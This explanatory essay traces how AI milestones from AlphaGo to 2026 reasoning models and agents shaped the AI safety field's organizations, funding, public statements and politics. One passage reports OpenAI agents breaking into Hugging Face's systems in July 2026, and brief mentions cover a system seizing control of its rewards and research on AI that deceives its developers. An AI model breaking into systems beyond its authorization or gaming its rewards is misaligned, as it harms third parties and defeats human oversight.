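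Amodei gave a fresher account in August 2016, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (Conn, 2016). Baum, who ran the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, asked him how he had become interested in safety. Amodei described speech recognition systems that did well on clear American speech but terribly on accents or background noise, and a Google photo classifier that had labeled people of color as gorillas. He said he had also become interested in reinforcement learning "in the last year", which began well before the match. AlphaGo came up as an example of a system with a clear objective, winning games.

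An earlier milestone brought Amodei into AI, the 2012 ImageNet contest win by a network called AlexNet. In the interview *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), he recalled seeing AlexNet near the end of graduate school, when AI "was actually starting to work". He then joined a speech recognition group at the Chinese company Baidu.

AlphaGo may have made readers more receptive to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, but the paper itself looks like a response to several years of deep learning and to the debate about AI risk that followed *Superintelligence* in 2014 and 2015. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, wrote that most of the discussion had been hypothetical and speculative, and that it needed grounding in real machine learning research.

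### Berkeley's new center

The Center for Human-Compatible AI announced its launch grant on August 29, 2016, five and a half months after the AlphaGo match. Open Philanthropy gave the center, led by Stuart Russell, $5,555,550 over five years.

Russell had been moving toward this for some time. He drafted the 2015 open letter and was its first signatory, according to the World Economic Forum's *The concerns of an artificial intelligence expert* (2015). *AI and Uncertainty* dates the idea behind much of his later work to an evening on the Paris Metro in the winter of 2014. He was listening to music on his way to a choir rehearsal when he decided that AI should be built to support the kind of human experience he was having.

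Some of the funding also came before the match. In December 2015, three months earlier, the Leverhulme Trust gave £10 million ($15 million) for a ten-year center on the future of intelligence at Cambridge (Oxford Martin School, *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence*, 2015). Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center*, announced that the center would have a branch at Berkeley under Russell. Russell's share was about $1.5 million over ten years, and he also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute.

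These sums weren't enough for Russell to open his own center. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* says he would not have announced one without substantial new funding, so the launch date depended on the foundation. Its staff had discussed supporting him several times before, but they began discussing a center more concretely only after deciding, earlier in 2016, to make AI risk a major priority for the year.

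AlphaGo could have influenced that decision. Open Philanthropy published its reasons in May 2016, two months after the match. Karnofsky wrote that he had long considered the problem important and neglected, but had doubted whether anyone could do useful work on it so early. Conversations about open technical problems helped change his mind, as did his new view that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years. He used DeepMind's 2013 Atari player to illustrate how a system might seize control of its own rewards.

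The center's leader was already working on its topic, and had part of his funding, before AlphaGo. The match may have made Open Philanthropy more willing to fund the center, but the foundation gave other reasons for doing so.

### What AlphaGo left unchanged

AlphaGo does not seem to have persuaded AI researchers in general to worry about advanced AI. Conn watched all four White House symposia on AI that summer and noticed that researchers often insisted that talks should cover only short-term issues. Many then described problems of control and transparency in their own work, which would also matter for advanced AI.

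Safety teams at companies stayed tiny. When Wiblin (2017) interviewed Amodei for *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, 16 months after the match, OpenAI had about 55 staff and a safety team of two, Amodei and Christiano, with a third person due in a few weeks. Amodei compared the work to installing a fire alarm, which is sensible whether or not a fire ever comes. He thought it might well be more likely than not that making AI safe would prove manageable.

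The team and DeepMind still published an important early paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback within the 18 months, in June 2017. Amodei and Christiano were already interested in safety before AlphaGo, so their work is weak evidence that the match drew anyone into safety research.

### GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

Amodei was far less relaxed by the end of 2020. He and six colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic at the beginning of 2021, about seven months after OpenAI described GPT-3. The number of new technical organizations tripled that year, and two more safety organizations, Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), opened.

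Anthropic's founders had helped build GPT-3 and had worked on scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves as its developers add data, computing power and parameters. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei said the group measured these trends on models that cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They forecast that the trends would hold for models costing up to $10 billion, and concluded that such models would have huge effects on the economy and probably on national security.

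The Future of Life Institute's podcast *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic* (2022), released almost nine months before ChatGPT, shows why the results both excited and worried people. Dario Amodei explained that prediction error fell smoothly as models grew, but particular abilities could appear suddenly. A model with 5 billion parameters always failed to add two three-digit numbers, while one with 100 billion got the answer right 70 or 80% of the time. Developers could therefore predict that a larger model would be better, but not which abilities it would have. Amodei thought this gave researchers a small-scale version of the worry that AI might change very fast as it approached human level.

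GPT-3 surprised even Amodei, who told Midha that GPT-2 had already convinced him in 2019. GPT-3 could write simple Python programs, although Python made up at most about 1% of its training data and nobody had deliberately selected it. He took this to mean that much better programming was only a matter of time.

The co-founders connect these results directly to their decision. "We could see it in front of us in 2020," one recalled in Anthropic's conversation, adding that if they had waited much longer, they would have passed a point of no return.

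### The dispute inside OpenAI

At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave a second reason, besides OpenAI's scaling results, why seven people left the company. The group thought OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted the scaling hypothesis but weren't taking seriously the need to build such powerful technology safely. In The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO talks about being labeled a doomer, his OpenAI departure*, he said more sharply that he left because he had lost trust in the leadership's sincerity. He had led the GPT-3 project, but others made the key decisions about governance, safety studies and releases. Fortune (2023) summarized his motive as a wish to build a more trusted model.

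Amodei was running an OpenAI competitor when he gave these accounts, so he had a commercial reason to stress the difference in trustworthiness. In the 2022 podcast, he and his sister Daniela, another co-founder, described the company more neutrally, as a "focused research bet" by people who wanted a whole organization devoted to scaling and safety together. They gave that description closer to the time of the events and before the rivalry over chatbots, but it could have left out a quarrel that the founders preferred not to discuss in public.

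GPT-3 and the scaling results probably explain why the people who left OpenAI felt urgency and what kind of organization they wanted, while the dispute with OpenAI's leaders explains why they started a new one. Without the scaling results, they could have taken jobs at a university or at DeepMind, and would have had little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on large models. If there had been no dispute, they might have responded to GPT-3 by expanding the safety work at OpenAI.

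One co-founder's reluctance supports this reading. He had joined OpenAI because it was a nonprofit where he could concentrate on safety, and he doubted that another AI company would be good for the world. He argued for a long time for starting a nonprofit that did only safety research, but gave way because of practical constraints. Another co-founder, a former physics professor, said the need for capital was one reason he couldn't simply continue in academia.

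Funding made Anthropic possible, but it doesn't seem to be why the founders started the company. Midha remembered a call in about 2020 in which Amodei said the company would need roughly $500 million. Its first funding round, led by Jaan Tallinn in May 2021, raised $124 million. The founders had left their jobs months before that round, with nowhere near $500 million.

A new organization does not necessarily bring new people into the field. When Anthropic opened, seven researchers and managers had changed employers, and most of them had already worked on safety. The field gained people later, when the company began hiring.

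Concern about safety helped to produce GPT-3, which in turn led to the founding of a safety-focused company. The co-founders recalled that scaling began as part of the OpenAI safety team's work, partly because they thought good forecasts would make people take safety seriously. They also wanted to train models from human feedback, and the existing models weren't capable enough.

### Redwood Research and ARC

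Christiano left OpenAI in January 2021 and announced ARC that April. ARC's early work was mostly theoretical and dealt with questions he had been writing about for years, such as how people could supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. This work didn't depend on GPT-3, though GPT-3 may have made the questions seem more pressing. The timing would fit a response to GPT-3 or to the upheaval at OpenAI.

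Redwood has a closer practical link to language models. In its first large project, Redwood tried to train a model to continue stories without ever describing an injury, as practice for preventing rare but disastrous failures. The experiment would not have been useful before models could write passable fiction. Progress in AI thus gave Redwood a problem to study, as adversarial examples had done for robustness researchers in the 2010s. Buck Shlegeris, one of its founders, had already worked in AI safety at MIRI.

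Philanthropic money was also easier to find than in 2016. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, Open Philanthropy's 2021 renewal for Russell's center was more than twice the original grant. A founder who had wanted to start an organization for years might have done so in 2021 simply because funding was easier to get.

The people who acted after GPT-3 were specialists. Safety's share of papers at the main machine learning conferences stayed flat in 2021, and no public letter or government institute followed GPT-3. One Anthropic co-founder remarked that in 2018 nobody would have expected the White House to call them in about language models, and this remained true for some time after GPT-3.

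### ChatGPT and the public statements of 2023

Specialists had less to learn from ChatGPT. Anthropic already had a first version of its chatbot, Claude, when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Amodei has said that the company delayed Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure Claude was safe and didn't want to start a race. The claim is favorable to Anthropic, but OpenAI also presented ChatGPT as closely related to a model it already had. People outside the safety field or at its edge changed their behavior most.

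In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists who developed deep learning. The institute had also organized the 2015 letter, which many of the same people signed, but that letter asked for research rather than a halt.

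The pause letter is dated March 22, 16 weeks after the release of ChatGPT but only eight days after the release of GPT-4, the model it names. Work on the letter may have begun before GPT-4 came out. Even so, treating it as a response to ChatGPT alone overlooks GPT-4's role.

Geoffrey Hinton announced on May 1 that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers. In 2015 he had expected true AI no sooner than 2070. He told The New York Times that he had once thought it was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer believed that. According to the newspaper, his view changed during 2022, as Google and OpenAI built larger systems. Because Hinton could see such systems at Google before the public did, ChatGPT may have influenced the timing of his announcement more than his views.

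The timing of Bengio's change matches ChatGPT's release more closely. He has said that trying ChatGPT in the months after its release made him realize human-level AI could be much closer than he had assumed. He had already signed the 2015 letter and planned a safety center in 2017, but in 2023 he began to devote much of his research and public speaking to catastrophic risk.

Both men signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, published on May 30, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed. Signing took little effort and committed nobody to do research, but the signatures are useful evidence of attitudes because the statement, unlike the 2015 letter, explicitly named extinction as the risk.

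Governments responded to ChatGPT within a year. An Anthropic co-founder recalled going to the White House with Amodei in 2023, where Vice President Kamala Harris and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told them in effect that the government was now watching. In November, Britain turned its AI taskforce into the first national AI safety institute, and the United States announced its own the same week. Neither AlphaGo nor GPT-3 had led to a similar response.

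FTX also collapsed in the month ChatGPT was released. The collapse reduced funding for AI safety, which makes it harder to compare what safety organizations did before and after the release.

### Networks that were ready before ChatGPT

The organizers of both 2023 statements were already at work before ChatGPT existed. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, describes the wider community behind the statements as a network that had been forming since the early 2000s and sustained itself through web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions. A student might join a campus group, read *Superintelligence*, follow the forums, and take a job at an AI company, and still exchange ideas with the same people.

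Ahmed and colleagues argue that members of this network had spread through technology companies, universities and policy organizations, which gave them lasting influence over how others thought about AI. When reporters and politicians on both sides of the Atlantic took an interest in existential risk, they turned to people who already had arguments, papers and proposals. The researchers also attribute part of the shift into the mainstream to the money Bankman-Fried committed in 2022, before ChatGPT's release.

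Their study explains how the community could respond so quickly, but it can't show how much attention the community would have received without ChatGPT. There is some reason to think it would have received much less, because the forums and career programs had existed for years, and neither AlphaGo nor GPT-3 had brought government ministers to them.

The voluntary safety policies that AI companies adopted in 2023 show how easily work that was already planned can be mistaken for a reaction to recent events. Anthropic published the first, its responsible scaling policy, that September. It commits the company to test its models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards when the models cross set thresholds. Amodei and Christiano first discussed the idea in late 2022, starting from a single limit on model size. Christiano then developed it outside the company because they thought other developers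 would be less likely to adopt a competitor's plan. ChatGPT was also released in late 2022, so the date doesn't show whether the discussion began before or after the release.

### Who responded, and how quickly

| Milestone | What followed | Delay | Who acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (March 2016) | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 3 months | Machine learning researchers already interested in safety |
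| AlphaGo (March 2016) | Center for Human-Compatible AI | 5½ months | Russell and a funder that had been in talks with him |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Anthropic | 7 months | People who had built GPT-3 |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | ARC | 11 months | A safety researcher leaving OpenAI |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Pause letter | Under 4 months | An existing institute and thousands of new signatories |
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | Extinction statement | 6 months | Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies |
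| ChatGPT (November 2022) | British and American institutes | 11 months | Governments |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared in June 2016, three months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It came sooner after its milestone than any of the other developments, but it is also one of the least likely to have been a response, because research of that kind usually takes longer than three months. The open letters of 2023 followed ChatGPT almost as quickly, but an open letter takes only weeks to write and sign, so they could plausibly have been responses.

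New organizations give a fairer comparison of speed. Anthropic opened 7 months after GPT-3, and the government institutes opened 11 months after ChatGPT, even though far more people had noticed ChatGPT. Anthropic's founders had a head start because they saw the scaling results before anyone else. The response from university researchers took longest to appear, with the number of conference papers jumping in 2024.

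With each milestone, the response spread to people further from the original field. It is hard to find anyone whom AlphaGo's match clearly influenced. GPT-3 influenced a small group who understood how it worked, and ChatGPT reached prominent scientists, the public and governments. The newcomers still relied on people already in the field. In April 2024, 17 months after ChatGPT's release, the American institute named Christiano its head of AI safety. He had helped write the 2016 paper and had founded ARC after GPT-3.

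## Reasoning models and agents, 2024 to 2026

From September 2024, capability milestones came so often that nearly everything the safety field did followed one within months. OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, that September. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download. Coding agents spread during 2025. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how many pairs of points on a plane can be one unit apart.

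Two other possible triggers for growth coincided with these milestones. In the summer of 2026, AI agents caused serious incidents, and employees of AI companies issued public warnings. Donors also expected a great deal of new money from people who had grown rich on AI company shares. The best way to separate the effects of capability, alarm and wealth is to check when people made each decision and what reasons they gave.

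| Date | Kind of event | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Capability | OpenAI releases o1. |
| January 2025 | Capability | DeepSeek releases R1. |
| July 2025 | Growth | Britain launches the Alignment Project, a research fund. |
| Late 2025 | Capability | Coding agents start to improve rapidly. |
| May 2026 | Capability | An OpenAI model disproves the Erdős unit distance conjecture. |
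| June 2026 | Growth | Resolution launches under its first name, Sequent. |
| July 16–21, 2026 | Warning | Hugging Face discloses a break-in, and OpenAI says its models did it. |
| July 23, 2026 | Growth | Jacob Tsimerman says he will work on AI safety at OpenAI. |
| July 28, 2026 | Warning | AI company employees publish "Pacing the Frontier". |
| September 8, 2026 | Growth | Tsimerman's institute launches. |
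| September 9, 2026 | Warning | News breaks that Jacob Coxon has resigned from Anthropic. |
| November 19, 2026 | Wealth | Anthropic's shares begin trading. |

OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI came forward five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. More than 1,100 AI company employees then signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to back tools for slowing automated AI development.

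Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) says the resignation put AI safety "in the spotlight". But much of the field's growth that year had begun before the resignation.

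### Growth that began before the break-in

Britain's Alignment Project started a year before the break-in. In Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, justified the project by saying that AI systems already exceeded human performance in some areas. This reason concerns AI capability in general, rather than o1 or any other single system. The project grew to £30 million. Wealth from AI companies is unlikely to explain the project because a government ran it, although Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the partners.

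Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's alignment nonprofit, grew partly out of that project. Irving was chief scientist at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose alignment team ran the fund. Clark (2026) reported the launch on June 15 in *Import AI 461*, a month before anyone outside Hugging Face and OpenAI could have known about the break-in.

Resolution cited two advances in AI capabilities as reasons for starting when it did. Coding agents had improved so much since late 2025 that they could run experiments, and the Erdős result was a dramatic example of models doing mathematical research. Earlier milestones had mostly given safety researchers new problems to study, such as adversarial examples, but the founders concluded that AI might now be able to do part of the alignment work as well. They also thought superintelligence might arrive within a few years.

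Progress in AI explains the new organization's plan and ambition better than its exact opening date, which depended partly on Irving's family circumstances. In *Reflections on AISI*, he wrote that he was leaving the institute for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and would start a nonprofit there.

The founders had also set a rough fundraising goal before the break-in, hoping at launch to raise an initial $100–150 million. When Resolution announced Coefficient Giving's grant, it explained that $108 million is the base amount and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant process took six weeks from the first conversation. If the grant was part of the $352 million that the foundation committed in August, those talks had started by about July 20, the day before OpenAI admitted its role. The break-in can't have inspired the request, though it may have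 made the foundation more willing to approve it.

Resolution aims to have 40 to 80 FTEs after two years, equal to 7–13% of the technical staff in McAleese's 2025 count. The field will gain fewer people than that, because all seven founders came from AISI or Timaeus, a smaller alignment nonprofit, and Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers. It concedes that this plan could worsen a shortage of people able to start other organizations and leave fewer openings for beginners.

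### A Fields medalist changes subject

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, won the Fields Medal in July 2026 and announced at the press conference that he was leaving to work on AI safety at OpenAI. OpenAI had admitted its part in the break-in only two days earlier, so he had probably decided before he knew about it.

Huxiu's *菲尔兹奖得主Jacob Tsimerman宣布加盟OpenAI安全部门* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, attributes Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman's decision to join OpenAI's safety department directly to the Erdős disproof. Tsimerman was one of nine mathematicians who checked the disproof. He said he had once tried the same approach and given up because it took too long. He expected AI to surpass people at mathematics soon, and had stopped accepting doctoral students because the profession might not last.

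He was worried about AI long before the Erdős result. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* describes a decade of growing concern, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways that AI could lead to the death of all or nearly all of humanity. The Erdős result seems to have moved him from writing about the problem to changing careers.

Other mathematicians were interested before 2026. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a six-week program, *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, in November and December 2025. Its organizers wrote that many mathematicians wanted to contribute.

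Tsimerman's own institute is harder to explain. Nichols (2026) reports in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* that in July Tsimerman still thought a company's laboratory was the best place for him to work on safety. Less than seven weeks later he launched the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which has no ties to any company. Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, dates the launch to September 8, the day before Coxon's resignation made the news, so the resignation can't have prompted it.

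The break-in and the employees' letter came early enough to have influenced Tsimerman, and he publicly welcomed the letter. But the reasons he gave Be Giant were about science. He argued that nobody yet has the right ideas for making superintelligence safe, and that mathematicians are used to working without knowing the answer. Money was also unusually easy to get. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the institute 12 days after first discussing it. This evidence suggests that AI's capability drew Tsimerman into the field and that quick funding made an independent institute possible. The summer's events may also have put him off working only inside a company, but that is a guess.

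Some of these moves may be part of a general flow of mathematicians into AI. Huxiu reports that senior scientists at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $1.5 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $350,000 for tenured professors. The prominent number theorist Ken Ono gave up his university chair in December 2025 to join a startup that builds AI for mathematics rather than working on safety.

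### Redwood Research and Epoch AI

Redwood Research is the best candidate for growth caused by an incident. It was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate the break-in. At the time, Redwood was running on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended a new grant about twice that size, and the foundation's description of Redwood's work mentions the investigation.

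Even here the break-in can't be the whole cause. Redwood could investigate because it already had staff, money and a reputation for research on AI systems that might deceive or resist their developers. Coefficient Giving also had a policy of pressing its strongest grantees to plan for larger budgets, and had sped up its grantmaking that spring. Its stated reasons for giving more to AI safety are shorter forecasts and expected donations, not the break-in.

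Epoch AI's expansion has even less to do with the incidents. The group is roughly tripling its capacity so it can test models more, collect more data and study the economics of AI. Its new three-year grant is more than double what Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years, or at least 2.7 times as much per year. Capability growth is the best-fitting explanation, since a group that tracks AI capabilities has more to do when they change quickly, though the same pool of expected wealth made the grant easier to afford.

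### Money that had not arrived yet

The surge in safety grants seems to reflect funders' expected wealth as well as AI progress and AI incidents, since Coefficient Giving's funding for other causes surged in the same year. It raised its 2026 allocation for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell, which mostly work on global health, from $175 million to $1 billion. It attributed this mainly to "our growing expectations of future giving" from its funders, and called it a one-off surge.

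That increase is almost sixfold, while the foundation's AI safety commitments were on track to nearly triple. So the expectation of wealth was enough to make funding grow as steeply as AI safety's in a field where no AI milestone had created new work. The comparison is flawed because a donor who thinks AI will soon transform the world might want to give more to every cause now. The foundation's biosecurity grants grew from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in 2026, but they are a worse comparison because fear of AI-assisted biological weapons can also raise them.

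Berger (2026) reports in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that the foundation's total giving grew by just over half in 2025, to more than $1 billion. Its AI safety commitments doubled, which raised AI safety from about a quarter of its giving to about a third. A richer donor with unchanged priorities would not have produced that shift, so growing wealth does not explain it well, though it is a strong explanation for the size of the 2026 surge.

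Berger also wrote that the foundation had spent 2025 preparing to give at a larger scale. The letter is dated March 12, 2026, four months before the break-in.

The sums donors expect are very large by the field's standards. In early September, Stan reported Berger's forecast that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. Anthropic listed on November 19, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares to charity, and that its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their stakes. At that valuation, the company's pledge is worth $75 billion on paper. If 1% of the pledge went to AI safety, the field would receive $750 million, more than twice what Coefficient Giving committed to it in 2025.

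This wealth began to affect grantmaking months before the share sale, because grantmakers expected it and acted early. When Resolution announced its grant, it named both the Anthropic listing and the OpenAI Foundation as likely sources of money.

Capability and wealth are hard to separate because AI companies are valuable for what their systems can do, so a milestone can make a donor both more worried and richer. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends on the value of the companies under scrutiny. If share prices fell while AI kept improving, a drop in safety funding would show that wealth had driven much of its growth.

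### Spending on the 2026 elections

Safety advocates had never been a large force in American elections before 2026. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that safety groups and individual donors spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races during the election cycle. Guardrails Alliance, a group backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million.

A fourth trigger, the AI industry's own political spending, explains this better than the other three. In 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political action committee (PAC) that opposes much AI regulation. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he decided to give after seeing the PAC's early fundraising. He feared a repeat of 2024, when cryptocurrency money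 influenced the positions of most candidates. Other donors also said their main fear was that industry spending would silence politicians.

Wealth from AI companies contributes to political funding on both sides of the AI safety debate. Donors on the safety side include an OpenAI researcher. Anthropic backs Public First, a group that gave another $3 million in October to support Scott Wiener, a California candidate who has long worked on AI safety.

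The incidents seem to have hurt the opposition more than they helped safety groups raise money. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter, and that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million after a backlash from OpenAI staff. The PAC and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million by mid-October. Hashim thinks its worst mistake was failing to foresee the rogue AI incidents and the public reaction to them. Some safety money came late, including $4 million from a new PAC called Tomorrow Together, but Curi's total covers the whole cycle, so it doesn't show how much donors gave after July.

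This spending also belongs in a separate series because it pays for campaigns rather than research. It supports candidates who have many different reasons for favoring AI regulation. It also follows the election calendar, so it will probably fall in 2027 regardless of progress in AI.

### Safety papers in China

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) also reports that 20 of the 28 main research groups are at universities. Shanghai AI Lab co-authored about one paper in ten.

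The break-in can't have caused a rise that ended three months before it. Western philanthropy isn't a likely cause either. Foreign nonprofits can fund work in China only through a registered office there or a Chinese partner, and Nick Corvino, who wrote about the field for the newsletter ChinaTalk, described independent safety researchers as having "basically no money".

The remaining explanation is capability, and DeepSeek's R1 is an obvious candidate because it gave Chinese researchers a strong domestic model to study. But the evidence is weak. It compares only two months, which can differ for reasons such as conference deadlines, and the counts are so small that the true rise could be anywhere from about 4% to 140%. AI research as a whole was also growing. A monthly series that starts before R1, compared with all Chinese AI papers, would be a much better test.

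### What shrank and what only moved

Some of the clearest losses to AI safety work came at OpenAI. In July 2023 the company had promised a fifth of its computing power to a "superalignment" team, formed to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. That October, a month after releasing o1, it disbanded a group that advised on readiness for human-level AI.

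Closing a team doesn't necessarily shrink the field. Of the superalignment team's two leaders, Jan Leike went to Anthropic to do similar work and Ilya Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI moved other members of the team elsewhere in the company. In a 2026 column, Olson still put the number of people working on safety at OpenAI at about 200.

More people left in 2026. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* (2026) describes Chloé Bakalar's exit in August as one of several high-profile departures within weeks, amid mounting concern about safety. Departures like hers and Coxon's suggest that alarming events can push people out of company safety jobs as well as draw them into the field. Coefficient Giving is counting on such departures. It believes many employees of leading AI companies could do more good by starting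 their own projects, and created Project Tailwind to find and fund such founders.

Britain's AISI lost its chief scientist and several alignment researchers to Resolution. Their move shows up as growth in a count of new organizations but as a loss in a count of government staff. Reorganizations can also make such counts misleading. In August 2026, the British research agency ARIA moved the program set out in *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) into a broader one, so the old name will disappear from lists of safety programs even if the work continues.

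Researchers and grantmakers are still in short supply. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its staff's time is the main limit on its impact.

### Effects that are still to come

Submissions to the main machine learning conferences of 2026 closed before the break-in, so the 2026 totals can't include papers responding to it. With the usual lag of 12 to 19 months, the first such papers should appear between July 2027 and early 2028. Most new organizations founded because of the break-in should open between mid-2027 and mid-2028, and doctorates should follow in the early 2030s.

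The field's largest funder approved Tsimerman's grant in 12 days and Resolution's in six weeks, so some of the grants from August and September 2026 could already be responses to July's events. Grants used to take 6 to 18 months, which would have put the first response in 2027. The recipients will need much longer to use the money. Tsimerman's institute begins its first full research semester in January 2027, and Resolution won't reach its planned size until about mid-2028.

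Money from Anthropic's listing will take longer still, and few grants from it are likely before the middle of 2027. Early shareholders usually have to wait several months before they can sell, and then choose causes and recipients.

By then the windows will overlap almost completely. An organization that opens in late 2027 could be a response to the break-in, Coxon's resignation, better agents or the founder's newly valuable shares, and Project Tailwind may have recruited the founder anyway. The opening date won't be enough to tell which of these explanations is right. Funders could help by starting now to record in each application when the applicant first had the idea and what prompted it.

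## Milestones that no visible growth followed

People remember AlphaGo, GPT-3 and ChatGPT partly because of what came after them. Several other advances between 1997 and 2020 impressed the public or specialists, but little of the recorded growth in AI safety can be connected to them.

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match that made international headlines. No AI safety organization existed, and none opened in the next two years. For 1998 and 1999, *Timeline of AI safety* lists only two books, by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and both were optimistic about machines more intelligent than people. MIRI opened in July 2000, initially to build a friendly, self-improving AI.

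Another IBM system, Watson, beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, with millions of people watching. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and an Oxford program on future technology opened that year, but both covered more than AI.

In June 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, a neural network design that processes all the words in a passage at once instead of one at a time. It set records in machine translation, and specialists quickly adopted it, but the public hardly noticed. That December DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It beat a leading program at each game, and chess players studied its games closely.

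Safety organizations received more money around then, but much of it had another cause. Cryptocurrency prices soared in 2017, and people who had grown rich from them gave to MIRI, whose later fundraisers never matched that year's. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI came in March 2017, before either result.

OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 lost to professional players in August 2018 and beat the world champions in April 2019. DeepMind revealed in January 2019 that its AlphaStar system had beaten two professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II. Both games require long-term planning with incomplete information, and many game fans watched the matches.

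AlphaFold 2 is a different case because much growth followed it. On November 30, 2020, DeepMind announced that the system could predict the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments. Biologists called it a breakthrough. Many technical safety organizations opened in the two years between that announcement and ChatGPT's release, but GPT-3 had come out only six months before AlphaFold 2, and Anthropic's founders talked about language models rather than proteins. If AlphaFold 2 had drawn people into AI safety, many of them would probably have studied biological risks, but hardly any papers in the conference survey were on that topic.

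The table compares how many technical organizations in McAleese's 2025 list opened in the two calendar years before each milestone's year and in the two calendar years after it.

| Milestones | Year | Opened in the two years before | Opened in the two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 0 | 0 |
| Watson | 2011 | 1 | 0 |
| Transformer and AlphaZero | 2017 | 5 | 2 |
| Dota and StarCraft systems, GPT-2 | 2019 | 3 | 12 |
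| AlphaFold 2 | 2020 | 2 | 23 |

Nine of the 12 organizations that followed the 2019 milestones opened in 2021, after GPT-3.

These counts describe the narrow field. Research in the broad sense grew throughout the later years, and ETO counted about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022. The 315% growth it reported works out to about 33% a year, but that figure compares only the first and last years, so it can't show whether any result in between changed the pace.

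### GPT-2 and the debate about publishing

GPT-2 got a stronger reaction from people in AI safety than the game-playing systems did. OpenAI announced the language model on February 14, 2019. It could write convincing news stories and showed some promise at translation. OpenAI was worried about misuse, so it released only a small version at first, followed by larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

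The staged release started an argument about when researchers should withhold their work. Connor Leahy, who had made his own copy of GPT-2, planned to release it but changed his mind in June 2019 after talking with OpenAI employees and Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous system, and that researchers needed accepted safety norms before then.

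The idea of withholding research was older than GPT-2. OpenAI wrote in its April 2018 charter that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing, and MIRI decided that November to keep most of its research private. GPT-2 gave people a real case to argue about, and the argument changed at least one person's behavior, as Leahy's decision shows.

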